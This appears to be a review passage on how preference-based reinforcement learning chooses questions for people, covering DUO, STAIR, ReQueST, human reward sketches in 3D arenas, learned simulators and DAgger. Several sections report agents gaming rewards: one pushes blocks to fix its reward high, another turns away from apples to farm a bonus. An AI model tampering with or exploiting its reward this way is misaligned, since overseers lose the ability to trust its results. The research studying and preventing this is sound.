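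Feng and colleagues tested DUO on seven simulated robot tasks against PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods, with five runs each. DUO did best on two of the three locomotion tasks and came slightly behind QPA on the third, a running cheetah. It did best on three of the four manipulation tasks. On the fourth, opening a door, all the methods reached a similar level, but DUO got there faster and used only about 2,760 questions, while the others used nearly their whole question budget.

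Part of this advantage came from timing. DUO asked fewer questions per round, so its budget lasted longer and more of its answers concerned later behaviour. When the researchers spread out the other methods' questions in the same way on the quadruped task, all of those methods improved, though DUO still did best. Saving some questions for later may therefore be an easy way to reduce misalignment.

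Removing any one of the three stages reduced performance. DUO still performed well when the simulated person was irrational in various ways, but QPA did slightly better than DUO when that person made random mistakes. This is possibly because DUO selects questions on which the reward models disagree, so a wrong answer may do more damage.

In the only test with a real person, someone already familiar with the task answered 150 questions for each method to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. With DUO the robot succeeded in all ten trials, but with PEBBLE it hardly stood up. The test had one participant and left out QPA, so it can't show how much is gained by selecting for uncertainty and variety as well as asking about recent behaviour.

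### Comparing like with like

Two recent clips can still make a poor question if they show different stages of a task. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAIR* that many tasks have stages. A robot opening a window, for example, has to grasp the handle and then pull it, and a clip of grasping is hard to compare with a clip of pulling. People who watched clips of an expert robot doing this task tended to prefer the clip from the later stage. The robot mostly learns from such answers that being nearly finished is good, which doesn't help it grasp better.

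STAIR learns how hard it is for the current policy to get from one state to another, and treats states that are easy to move between as belonging to the same stage. It then favours pairs that are both uncertain and close together by this measure. With 2,000 questions about opening a door, STAIR succeeded 78% of the time and PEBBLE 29%. With 10,000 questions, the success rates were 100% and 93%. STAIR also outperformed QPA on all the multi-stage tasks. It did worse when the researchers updated its distance measure less often, so it too depends on keeping up with the policy as it changes.

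### Asking about where the policy could go next

Other methods widen the range of behaviour that people see. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models judged familiar trajectories reliably but did badly on unfamiliar ones the policy produced while exploring. Their agent deliberately explores poorly covered areas near its current behaviour, and the questions mix familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. *SENIOR* (2025) rewards an agent for visiting states that are common in the clips people preferred but rare in its own experience.

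Another approach is to keep predicted rewards high for behaviour people haven't judged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has people compare the behaviour that currently scores highest with that of a trusted reference policy. In a test with tomatoes on a grid, the reference policy usually won these comparisons early on, although it reached only three of the tomato squares. Ordinary training then raised the predicted reward of whatever the reference policy did, and the agent stopped trying anything else. The remedy was to push the reward model towards changing only by lowering rewards, and only when its ranking contradicted a person's answer. The predicted reward for untested behaviour then stayed high enough for the agent to try it.

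*OPRIDE* (2026) learns from a fixed set of recordings, so there may be no current behaviour to follow. Like the rule of Lindner and colleagues, it looks for information about the best policy rather than about the reward.

With all of these methods except OPRIDE, the agent has to do something before anyone can judge it, even if it is dangerous. Hu and colleagues give an example of a wasted question in which a robot that is learning to pick up blocks gets advice about not harming people. The advice won't improve the robot's grasp, but its designer would want it to have that advice before it could hurt anyone. An agent that asks only about its own behaviour may also never learn about a trap it hasn't entered, as happened with some of the methods Reddy and colleagues tested.

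## Imagined driving and the search for unsafe states

Reddy and colleagues designed their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation"), so that a person can warn an agent about dangers it hasn't yet met. The person labels imaginary trajectories before the agent starts work. The method runs as follows:

1. Record some behaviour in the real environment. In a summary of the work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) suggest random trajectories or safe demonstrations by an expert.
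2. Train two models on the recordings. One generates plausible starting states, and the other is a dynamics model.
3. Search for simulated trajectories that score highly on an acquisition function.
4. Ask the person to label every step of each trajectory with a reward.
5. Refit an ensemble of reward models to all the labels so far, and go back to step 3.
6. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, deploy an agent that plans with it.

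The agent in step 6 simulates several sequences of actions, chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first few actions and then plans again. Because it plans this way instead of learning by trial and error, it can avoid a hazard it has never touched if both models are accurate.

### Trading information against realism

The search in step 3 looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

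$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is the acquisition function and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the two learned models. The second term breaks down into one part for the starting state and one for each step:

$$\log p(\tau)=\log p(s_0)+\sum_t\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight the search gives to realism. At zero, the search maximises the score alone, so the car in a clip may jump across the map if a jump scores well. At very high values, the search returns the trajectory with the highest probability under the models, however little anyone would learn from it. The optimiser uses gradients to make repeated small changes to the trajectory that increase the total.

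Suppose that query A has $J=2$ and $\log p=-50$, while query B has $J=1$ and $\log p=-10$.

| $\lambda$ | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.9 | A |
| 0.025 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| 0.1 | −3 | 0 | B |

The choice switches from A to B at $\lambda=0.025$, where A's extra point of $J$ exactly offsets its 40-point disadvantage in log-probability. That disadvantage means B is about $2\times10^{17}$ times as likely as A, so a small $\lambda$ can select trajectories that are close to impossible.

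The switching point also depends on the units of $J$. If $J$ is a predicted reward and the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, A and B score 20 and 10, and the choice doesn't switch until $\lambda=0.25$. Disagreement, reward and novelty have different units, so the same $\lambda$ may keep one kind of query realistic but barely restrain another.

Realism here means only that the trajectory starts in a plausible state and follows the learned physics. The formula has no term for how likely the agent is to choose the actions, so a trajectory in which the car steers into a field can count as realistic. Unlike methods that keep questions close to the current policy, ReQueST generates questions about possible trajectories whether or not the agent would choose them.

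### Where the four kinds of query went

ReQueST uses four acquisition functions: disagreement among the reward models, highest predicted reward, lowest predicted reward, and novelty. Reddy and colleagues tested them on three tasks. The first was classifying handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The second was moving a point across a square to a goal region while avoiding a trap region. The third was Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees the track from above and has to visit as many new patches of road as possible while staying off the grass.

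| What the search looked for | Navigation | Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The edges of the goal and the trap | Driving to the edge of the road and slowing down |
| Highest reward | Inside the goal | Driving along the road and taking a turn |
| Lowest reward | Inside the trap | Leaving the road as fast as possible |
| Novelty | The corners of the square | Standing still |

The driving clips came from a fully trained reward model, so earlier queries may have looked different. By the end of training, the models' predictions would mostly agree about the middle of the road and the middle of the grass, and any remaining disagreement would be about exactly where the boundary lies. Searching for disagreement therefore leads to a boundary, as Lang and Baum's search between two digits did, though people can recognise the edge of a road.

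Highest-reward queries are meant to catch reward hacking. Suppose the reward model extends the goal region too far to the right. A search for high reward may then produce an imagined trajectory that stops in the extra part. The person labels it as worthless, and the refitted model shrinks the region. An agent trained in the real environment could make the same mistake, but people would notice the error only after the agent had acted on it.

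The realism term mattered most for novelty. In Car Racing videos on Reddy, Dragan and colleagues' project website, lowering the emphasis on realism made most queries more extreme versions of the same behaviour. In the novelty query, however, the car went from standing still to heading for the white void beyond the edge of the map. The void was unlike anything the person had labelled, but a label for it would do little to help a car on the road.

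On the digits, novelty queries became repetitive, even though the novelty score is meant to prevent repetition. Some measures of novelty inherently lead to repetition. Suppose a learner can ask about any number from 0 to 1, already has ten labels at 0, and measures novelty by average distance from the labelled points. It first asks about 1, the farthest point. The ten labels at 0 still outweigh the new label in the average, so the learner asks about 1 ten times in a row before any other point scores as high. If it measured distance to the nearest labelled point instead, it would ask about 0.5 right after its first question about 1.

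### Why ask about the trap so often

Lowest-reward queries give the reward model the labels it needs from the trap. They are very unrepresentative, because they concentrate on a small part of the environment where a good agent should spend no time, but for the same reason a good agent's own behaviour supplies very few of these labels. An agent that enters an unsafe state in one clip out of 1,000 would have to produce about 10,000 clips to supply ten examples, and would have ten accidents in the process. Simulating an accident and having a person label it takes only the person's time and some computation.

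Reddy and colleagues tested each kind of query by removing them one at a time. In Car Racing, removing the lowest-reward queries hurt performance most. This may be because the other queries gave the model few clear examples of driving on grass. The car stayed on the road in highest-reward clips, slowed down at the road's edge in disagreement clips, and was parked in novelty clips. Leike and Reddy report that the usefulness of each kind of query depended on the task and on how many labels the learner already had.

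A search for low predicted reward can't discover a trap by itself. If nobody has labelled anything near the trap, the reward model has no data that would lead it to predict a low reward there, so the search will go somewhere else. Another kind of query has to land in the trap first, perhaps because the models disagree about that area or because it is far from everything labelled so far. Once a few labels have marked the trap as bad, lowest-reward queries can return to it and gather more detail. Their benefit then falls quickly, since another label from the middle of a known trap only confirms what the model already predicts. The remaining uncertainty is at the edges, which queries based on model disagreement cover better.

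An agent may also recognise danger without avoiding it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, reran ReQueST on Car Racing with a reward of 10 for a good step (reaching a new patch of road) and −1 for an unsafe one (touching the grass or kerb). With those rewards, an agent that classified grass correctly could still gain by driving on it for nine steps to reach one more patch of road.

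The paper's own method gives safety more weight. A person watches two simulated clips and first says whether each one is safe. If only one is safe, the method automatically prefers it, and the reward model treats that preference as certain. If both are safe, the person chooses between them, but the model treats that choice as only 75% certain. After 500 comparisons, the car trained this way touched the grass significantly less than cars trained on ordinary comparisons. It slowed down on bends and collected less reward than the car trained on comparisons with an "equal" option.

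### Tests from the opposite corner

The navigation test checked whether an agent could learn about a trap that it had no reason to visit. The agent started in the lower left corner in the training environment, but in the test environment it started in the upper right, near the trap, and had to get around it to reach the goal. Methods that collect data by running the agent in the training environment quickly find the goal and then stop exploring, so they are unlikely to learn about the upper right corner.

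Leike and Reddy report that ReQueST's reward model accurately captured the boundaries of the goal and the trap, while the baseline methods did not learn about the trap at all. Charts in their summary show ReQueST's crash rate falling from about 90% to almost zero as the number of labels grew. Crash rates for the baselines, whose queries used random or reward-maximising trajectories from the training environment, stayed between about 70% and 90%. ReQueST's success rate fluctuated between roughly 60% and 80%, so a sizeable share of its later runs neither crashed nor reached the goal. In Car Racing, ReQueST reached a reward of almost 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000.

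ReQueST's lead depended on the agent's starting point changing between training and test. When the two environments matched, the baselines did as well or better. That makes sense because the agent's own trajectories are then a good sample of the situations it will meet, and labels for states far from them are mostly wasted. Hu and colleagues' advice to ask only about recent behaviour suits this case. ReQueST is better suited to a designer who expects the agent to start somewhere new, or who thinks even one visit to an unsafe state is unacceptable.

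It is hard to judge how far the results carry over to other environments. Each was an average over only three random seeds, and Reddy and colleagues had built the test environment to differ from the training one in a way that would expose the baselines' weakness. This fairly demonstrates the problem they set out to solve, but it doesn't show how often real deployments differ from training in that way, or whether ReQueST would find a hazard that its designers hadn't built into the environment.

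### How much realism each task needed

Reddy and colleagues also varied $\lambda$. A low value worked best for navigation, an intermediate one for the digits, and a high one for Car Racing.

The navigation result probably follows from the starting-state term. In training, the agent always began in the lower left, so a trajectory that starts beside the trap has a very low $p(s_0)$. A high $\lambda$ would keep the queries close to the trajectories seen in training, and the person would never get to label the trap. Unrealistic queries also do little harm in this task, because a state is just a pair of coordinates. Someone who knows where the trap is can label any point on the square, regardless of how the agent got there.

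A state in Car Racing is an image. The search adjusts this image indirectly, through a short list of numbers that a neural network, the decoder, turns into pixels. Many lists decode into something that isn't a road, a field or anything else with a correct label. A high $\lambda$ keeps the search near lists that resemble the recordings, but the driving queries were still incomprehensible until Reddy and colleagues added more constraints to the search.

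Programs supplied all the labels in the experiments, as the documentation for the *ReQueST* code confirms, so nobody had to make sense of these clips. According to Kazantzidis and colleagues, the labeller in Car Racing was a reward model trained on many expert and random demonstrations. Such a model labels any frame, however strange, and always gives the same frame the same label. People shown the blurs between a 5 and a 7 didn't always give a label, and they didn't always label the same image the same way. The best $\lambda$ for a human labeller may therefore be higher than these experiments suggest, particularly on the digits.

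### A person at the keyboard

Kazantzidis and colleagues replaced the program with a real user, who labelled frames as good, neutral or unsafe and could skip any that were unclear or contained simulator artefacts. They compared ReQueST with a much simpler method, in which the learner took its clips from the user's own driving. The user drove inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, exploring freely and sometimes leaving the road on purpose.

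| | ReQueST's optimised clips | Clips from the user's drives |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used for the best model | 3,675 | 2,205 |
| Time spent labelling | About 102 minutes | About 61 minutes |
| Time spent producing the clips | About 242 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Average diversity score | 14.38 | 25.64 |

ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate each 50-step clip. Each new clip depended on the previous labels, so the user had to wait for about 70% of the session. The optimised clips also formed tighter clusters than the clips from the user's drives. The agent trained on the optimised clips earned less reward over ten trials than the agent trained on the drives, although the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.06), and there was no difference in how often the two agents touched the grass.

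ReQueST had clips in a few regions where the user's drives had none. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these were probably rare situations that the agent needn't prioritise. That assumption is risky for a method meant to find rare hazards, but in this game the extra coverage brought no measurable gain in safety. Grass borders the whole track, and any player knows to avoid it. An automatic search has more to offer when people would recognise a hazard on sight but wouldn't think to look for it. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest training a good reward model on the user's drives first, then running a few rounds of optimised queries to cover what the user missed.

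People couldn't judge many clips of ordinary driving inside a learned simulator. In a separate test with 600 pairs of clips from the user's drives, two labellers both skipped 172 pairs (29%). Some contained artefacts, and others were ambiguous or awkward to compare, such as one car leaving the grass while the other drove onto it. No optimiser had selected these clips for an extreme score, so the share of skipped pairs could be higher for synthesised queries.

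Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) reduced the work in another way in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. They object that ReQueST asks for a label at every step. Labeling one 50-step clip took the user in the rerun about 80 seconds. Their method asks only which of two simulated trajectories is better, and it takes the trajectories from the planner that already controls the robot. The planner tries a batch of action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones close to those, and repeats. By the final round the sequences look much alike, and people would struggle to compare them. Liu and colleagues therefore save some trajectories from every round, including poor ones from the early rounds, and choose pairs from this mixture by information gain. The planner already produces the poor trajectories, so the method doesn't need a separate search for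 them.

### Hazards missing from the simulator

ReQueST avoids unsafe states while it trains the reward model, but it first needs recordings to train the simulator. The original experiments collected these recordings through random exploration, which may itself enter unsafe states. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out this weakness in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, and they tested the method with human contractors and safer recordings.

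Recording only safe behaviour creates a different problem. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the recordings. If the car drives into that region, the learned simulator predicts that it will teleport out to a safe position. A person labelling a clip of this prediction would see a car approach a hazard and then appear somewhere harmless, and might reasonably mark most of the frames as fine.

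The realism term may not catch the error, because $\log p(\tau)$ comes from the same faulty simulator. If the simulator confidently predicts the jump, the clip gets a high probability, and raising $\lambda$ makes the search more likely to choose it. Checking whether each predicted state looks normal doesn't help either, since the safe position at the end is an ordinary one. Seo and colleagues instead measure how much an ensemble disagrees about the result of each action. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, their system treats the action as a potential failure, and the robot steers away. They built this for controlling robots, but a query generator could use the same measure to flag clips that people shouldn't be asked to label.

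*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the robot's caution as it runs by comparing the simulator's predictions with what the sensors measure. This can correct a simulator that is too optimistic, but only after the robot has started acting, so it doesn't help an overseer labelling simulated clips beforehand.

People can also correct the simulator directly. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing someone two simulated clips and asking which is more physically realistic. They train the dynamics model on the answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\log p(\tau)$ in place of the total reward. The wording of the question matters. In their example, one agent reaches the end of a maze in seven steps, and another takes three by passing through a wall. Someone asked which agent did better may choose the second, and a reward model would then learn to favour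 the simulator's mistake.

ReQueST is less exposed to this than methods based on comparisons, because the person labels each step separately and reaching the goal deserves the same label however the agent got there. The planner is still exposed, because it chooses actions using the same dynamics model and may head for a gap in the wall that doesn't exist.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested their idea with a program that always chose the clip closer to the true physics. Training a simulator from scratch took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing simulator took far fewer. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 93.2% when the clips started from random places, and to 97.2% when they started mostly where an ensemble of simulators made differing predictions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing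 boxes, 100,000 comparisons made the simulator worse when the clips started from random places, but improved it when they started from places where predictions differed.

These queries target the situations that a high $\lambda$ tends to rule out. A designer could use both, repairing the simulator where it is uncertain before asking anyone about rewards there. But people can reject a car that teleports only because they know cars don't teleport. They would have a harder time spotting a simulated skid that ends a metre too early, and a planner that relies on it could still leave the road. If the simulator was never trained on a particular hazard, its clips may not show that hazard, so people would have no chance to correct how it is simulated.

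Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including some failures in the recordings from the start. These can be past accidents or staged ones that do limited damage, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. For accidents that are unacceptable even when staged, such as driving off a cliff, they treat states close to the edge as unsafe. The simulator can learn those states from controlled drives, and the person can label them without seeing a car fall.

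## Human contractors and a learned 3D simulator

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz and colleagues moved ReQueST to a 3D world and paid contractors to record the behaviour that trained the simulator and to judge the clips it generated. Some clips were too blurred or distorted to interpret, and how the contractors handled them affected what the agent learned.

### Apples, edges and blocks

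The agent sees an arena in first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels and eats apples by moving close to them. Two apples are in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode lasts up to 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off. In the dangerous-blocks version, the agent can tamper with the reward the environment sends it, because the distance between two red blocks determines that reward and the agent can bump into them. The environment moves one block back into place at every step, but if the agent shifts the other, the rewards stay wrong for the rest of the episode. Touching either block counts as unsafe. Each version came in three sizes, and the larger arenas were easier because the hazards were farther from the apples.

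Twenty contractors spent eight hours each recording about 15,000 episodes to train the simulator. The researchers told them to explore as widely as possible without falling or touching the blocks, and not to chase apples every time. The keyboard allowed only a few fixed actions, so the researchers randomly varied the strength of each one. Otherwise the simulator would have had no data on the intermediate actions an optimiser might later choose.

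### Drawing the reward by hand

People gave feedback as *reward sketches*. A contractor watched a 50-frame clip and drew a curve with the mouse, whose height at each moment showed how well the agent was doing. The instructions set out these heights, which the researchers then rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| What the clip shows | Height |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
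| An apple close by | 5 |
| The agent moving closer to the apple | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The agent too close to the edge or a block | −10 |
| A picture too blurred or distorted to interpret | 0 |

In the first round, the simulator produced 500 clips from random actions, and a contractor sketched them in eight hours. The researchers trained a reward model on the sketches and used it to search for 200 more clips, 100 with the highest predicted reward and 100 with the lowest. Sketching those took another two hours. (The paper also says that a sketch takes about 90 seconds. At that rate 700 sketches would take 17.5 hours, so the 10-hour total may be too low.)

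Every clip started from a real image in the contractors' recordings, and the search could change only the agent's actions. This partly replaced the realism term in the original method, because the simulator generated every later frame and the search couldn't simply move the agent across the arena. But an unusual series of actions could still make the simulator produce nonsense. The search also left out disagreement and novelty, so it didn't directly target situations where the reward model lacked data.

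### Two apples and far fewer falls

The finished agent planned much as in the original method, using 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each and replanning every 50 steps. Rahtz and colleagues compared it with three other agents. The table shows the results in the cliff-edge arena.

| Agent | Source of its reward | Apples eaten, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST with sketches | Reward sketches | About 2 |
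| ReQueST with sparse labels | "Good", "unsafe" or "neutral" labels | Barely 1 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | The true reward | 3 |
| Random actions | None | About 1 |

Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were contractors' mistakes while recording. The researchers hadn't tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, so more careful recording could bring the number of falls close to zero.

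Some recordings showed falls, so the agent might have needed those accidents to learn about the edge. To check, the researchers removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new simulator, collected new sketches and retrained the reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before, probably because the remaining recordings still showed the edge from nearby and contractors gave any close approach the lowest height in their sketches. The control shows that the method doesn't need recordings of accidents, but it doesn't show that the method works without recordings of close approaches to the hazard.

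In the dangerous-blocks arena, the standard agent hardly did the task. It pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and after that, eating apples didn't change it. Only ReQueST with sketches managed the task. Its reward came from a model of people's sketches, so moving the blocks didn't raise it. It still touched the blocks more often than it fell in the other arena, because they were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

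These results don't show how much the optimised clips contributed, since the paper reports no comparison with a second round of random clips. The agent's performance levelled off after about 250 sketches, so many of the 700 may have added little.

### Ten useful clips out of 500

Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. This explains the poor results with sparse labels, which marked a frame as good only when the agent ate an apple. Contractors could make better use of the same kind of clip with sketches, because they could reward the agent for approaching an apple even if it never reached it.

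Frames close to an apple were still scarce, so the researchers balanced the training batches. They sorted the frames by sketched value and drew 40% of each batch from frames close to an apple, 30% from frames close to a hazard and 30% from the rest. This ensured that rare situations influenced the reward model, but it couldn't add variety. Training used 20,000 batches of 64 frames. If 400 frames were close to an apple, each would appear about 1,280 times, and the model could memorise those particular views.

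Sketches based on distance also created a new problem, because an agent could earn the most by walking up to an apple and staying there. So the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. The agent learned to exploit this by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, looking back, and then repeating this.

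Better sketches could not have fixed this. Contractors were instructed to sketch 0 as soon as the apple was out of view, so even an accurate sketch of an agent turning away would trigger the bonus. The optimised clips were also unlikely to expose the problem, because the search maximised only predicted reward, while the agent maximised predicted reward plus the bonus.

### What a zero teaches

The simulator's apples sometimes appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long sequences could become a jumble of colours. The contractors had to sketch a reward of 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening, and to treat an apple as absent if they weren't sure it was there. But they also sketched 0 for a clear view of a wall, so the reward model's training labels didn't distinguish an unclear view from a clear view of nothing important.

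That could make a dangerous plan look harmless. Suppose a simulated path leaves the agent beside the edge for the last 50 of its 100 steps. The path loses about 24 points after discounting if the frames are clear and the model predicts −1 for each, but it loses nothing if the frames blur and the model has learned to predict 0 for blurry frames. Blurs are probably more common near hazards, because careful contractors spend little time there and the simulator has less data to learn from. A shimmering apple could cause the opposite error if it vanished from the simulation when the agent was close, because the predicted reward would drop and the bonus would count the apple as eaten.

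Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip unclear frames, which avoids false labels. But the reward model will still make predictions for blurry frames when the agent plans, without having been trained on labels for them. A separate "can't tell" label would let the planner treat those frames as a risk.

In another test, Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted some of the answers used to train their racing car. When both clips in a pair were safe, randomising 60% of the answers did little harm to the version of their method that gave safety extra weight. When at least one clip was unsafe, the method partly withstood up to 10% wrong answers but broke down above 15%. Giving a zero to a blurred frame beside a cliff is closer to a wrong answer about an unsafe clip.

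How clear the images need to be depends on what people have to judge. Kazantzidis and colleagues also cut the number of recordings used to train their simulator from 600 to 25. The simulator could then barely reproduce a bend in the road, but the car trained with safety answers did only slightly worse, perhaps because people can tell grass from road in a crude image. With only 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. Contractors judging the distance to an apple needed more detail, and Rahtz and colleagues suspect that low image quality caused many of their reward model's mistakes. More recordings may not have fixed the images, since even a simulator trained on 100,000 produced some blurs. Rahtz and colleagues think the simulator's design was the main limit.

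### A low test error and a poor agent

The researchers tested the reward model on held-out sketches, but its error on them did not predict the agent's performance well. One of the two main reasons they give is that the agent was very sensitive to exact values. If the true height near an apple was 0.72 and the model predicted 0.68, the squared error would be only 0.0016, but the prediction would fall below the 0.7 threshold and the agent would lose the 100-point bonus.

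The other reason is that the clips came from random actions and from searches for extreme rewards, so they didn't necessarily cover the states the agent would reach in use. A competent agent spends much of its time on ordinary approaches to apples. The reward model often failed there, for example by not predicting steadily higher reward as the agent got closer. A test set drawn from the same clips can miss such errors, because it has the same gaps as the training data.

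The researchers tried to make a better test set by walking straight up to apples in the simulator and carefully sketching the clips themselves. They gave up because they would have had to do this for all six arenas. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings by running the agent in the actual environment, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real application. The reported training falls are all contractors' mistakes, so they exclude any falls during this tuning.

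Kazantzidis and colleagues found a similar gap when they changed the colours of their racetrack. The car coped with a new colour for either the grass or the road, but did much worse when both changed. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. More clips of the original track would not have revealed the weakness.

### Checking the model by hand

The most useful check was to explore the simulator with the keyboard while watching a graph of the predicted reward. Researchers could see whether the reward rose near an apple, or what happened if they backed off the cliff. They could also start from a moment when the deployed agent had failed and look at the plans it had rejected. In one case, the agent had simulated a path to a visible apple and turned away because the reward model didn't respond to the apple.

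This kind of probing is slow, so the researchers couldn't use it to compare large numbers of models. It also finds only the problems the tester thinks to look for. A quicker check was to sort the sketches by how badly a small reward model fitted them, since the worst-fitted sketches were often mistakes.

Ideally, the person who decides when to stop asking questions would first watch the agent complete whole episodes in the simulator. This simulator didn't stay coherent for that long or match the real arena closely enough, so the person had to judge from shorter clips and spot checks, all of which depended on the same simulator.

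The researchers also made the simulation easier by choosing where the agent started. In the blocks arena, the agent always started where the blocks were likely to be in view, because otherwise the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places. A real robot may well start with a hazard behind it.

### Hazards without a warning

The contractors could mark the cliff as dangerous without seeing a fall because the agent has to approach the edge first. Some accidents happen without any visible warning, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that an agent might still be safe if it stays close to behaviour that people have rewarded, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. But staying close to rewarded behaviour isn't always enough. The red blocks were often on the way to the apples, so the agent had to learn to avoid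 them.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, asked people a more precise question about accidents. They generated 5- to 10-second videos from hospital injury reports and asked five raters to mark the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. The answer locates the change from safe to unsafe even if the danger builds gradually. The researchers dropped videos that broke the laws of physics and those where the raters' times had a standard deviation of one second or more, which left 287 videos.

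Dropping unclear videos makes sense here because the aim was to test AI models against reliable answers. When training a reward model, however, doing so could remove the hazards people find hardest to judge. A one-second spread is also long for some accidents, since a cup falls a metre in less than half a second.

Hazards that nobody can recognise are even harder to deal with. The contractors didn't have to understand how the red blocks affected the reward, because their instructions said that touching them was bad. But Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't detect. Sharper images and more clips wouldn't help with that. The researchers say that solving this problem will take progress in scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge behaviour they couldn't assess alone.

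### Feedback on newer simulators

Simulators have improved a great deal since 2022. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) adapted a video generator to predict what a robot arm's cameras would see, and its predictions stayed coherent for more than 20 seconds. They trained it on about 95,000 recordings, including 19,000 failed attempts. Predicting the view from the robot's wrist as well as from the side reduced errors such as an object jumping into the gripper without contact.

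To get varied clips, Guo and colleagues reworded the robot's instructions or moved its arm to a new starting position. People then judged 400 simulated attempts at each task, and the researchers kept 25 to 50 successful ones to train the robot further. The robot's real-world success rate on unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. This is good evidence that people can give useful feedback on simulated clips, although they had to judge at least eight for each one kept. The robot improved mainly at following instructions. The simulator still handled collisions and sliding objects poorly, and the researchers don't expect it to be accurate enough to improve the robot's physical skill at familiar tasks.

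In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Google DeepMind's video generator Veo to test existing robot policies. People scored eight-second simulated attempts as successes or failures. The scores ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

They also searched for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards into the starting image and letting the policy act. In one simulation, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

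This narrows the coverage gap, because the clips show what the policy itself would do in a dangerous scene rather than what an optimiser could make it do. Recreating the scenes confirmed that these dangers were real, but not how many others the simulator had missed. Simulated objects still sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something else, and contact with small objects was hard to simulate. Choromanski and colleagues therefore recommend combining large numbers of simulated tests with a few careful ones on real robots.

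## Robots that ask for help while acting

Tests in a simulator cover only the scenes that the simulator can produce. A working robot will encounter other scenes, and it may have to be in one before it can ask a person what to do there. *Interactive imitation learning*, in which a robot learns to copy an expert and keeps getting that expert's help while it practises, normally gathers data this way.

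### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

The simplest kind of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy on recordings of an expert. Experts make few mistakes, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. A car that drifts slightly off the expert's line gets a view that was rare in training, steers a little worse and drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps of its own. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the policy would make one mistake on average if it stayed in the expert's states, but this bound allows 100.

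Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart racing game whose track floats in space. In each round, a human expert supplied the steering for about 1,000 images, or one lap. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike.

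They also tried Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. A Mario trained only on the expert's own play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's Mario got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states and it learned to get out. But early mistakes determine which states the expert labels, and a better policy may never visit those states again. Many of the early labels probably showed Mario stuck in the same place. The average distance rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long, when the expert chose half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on.

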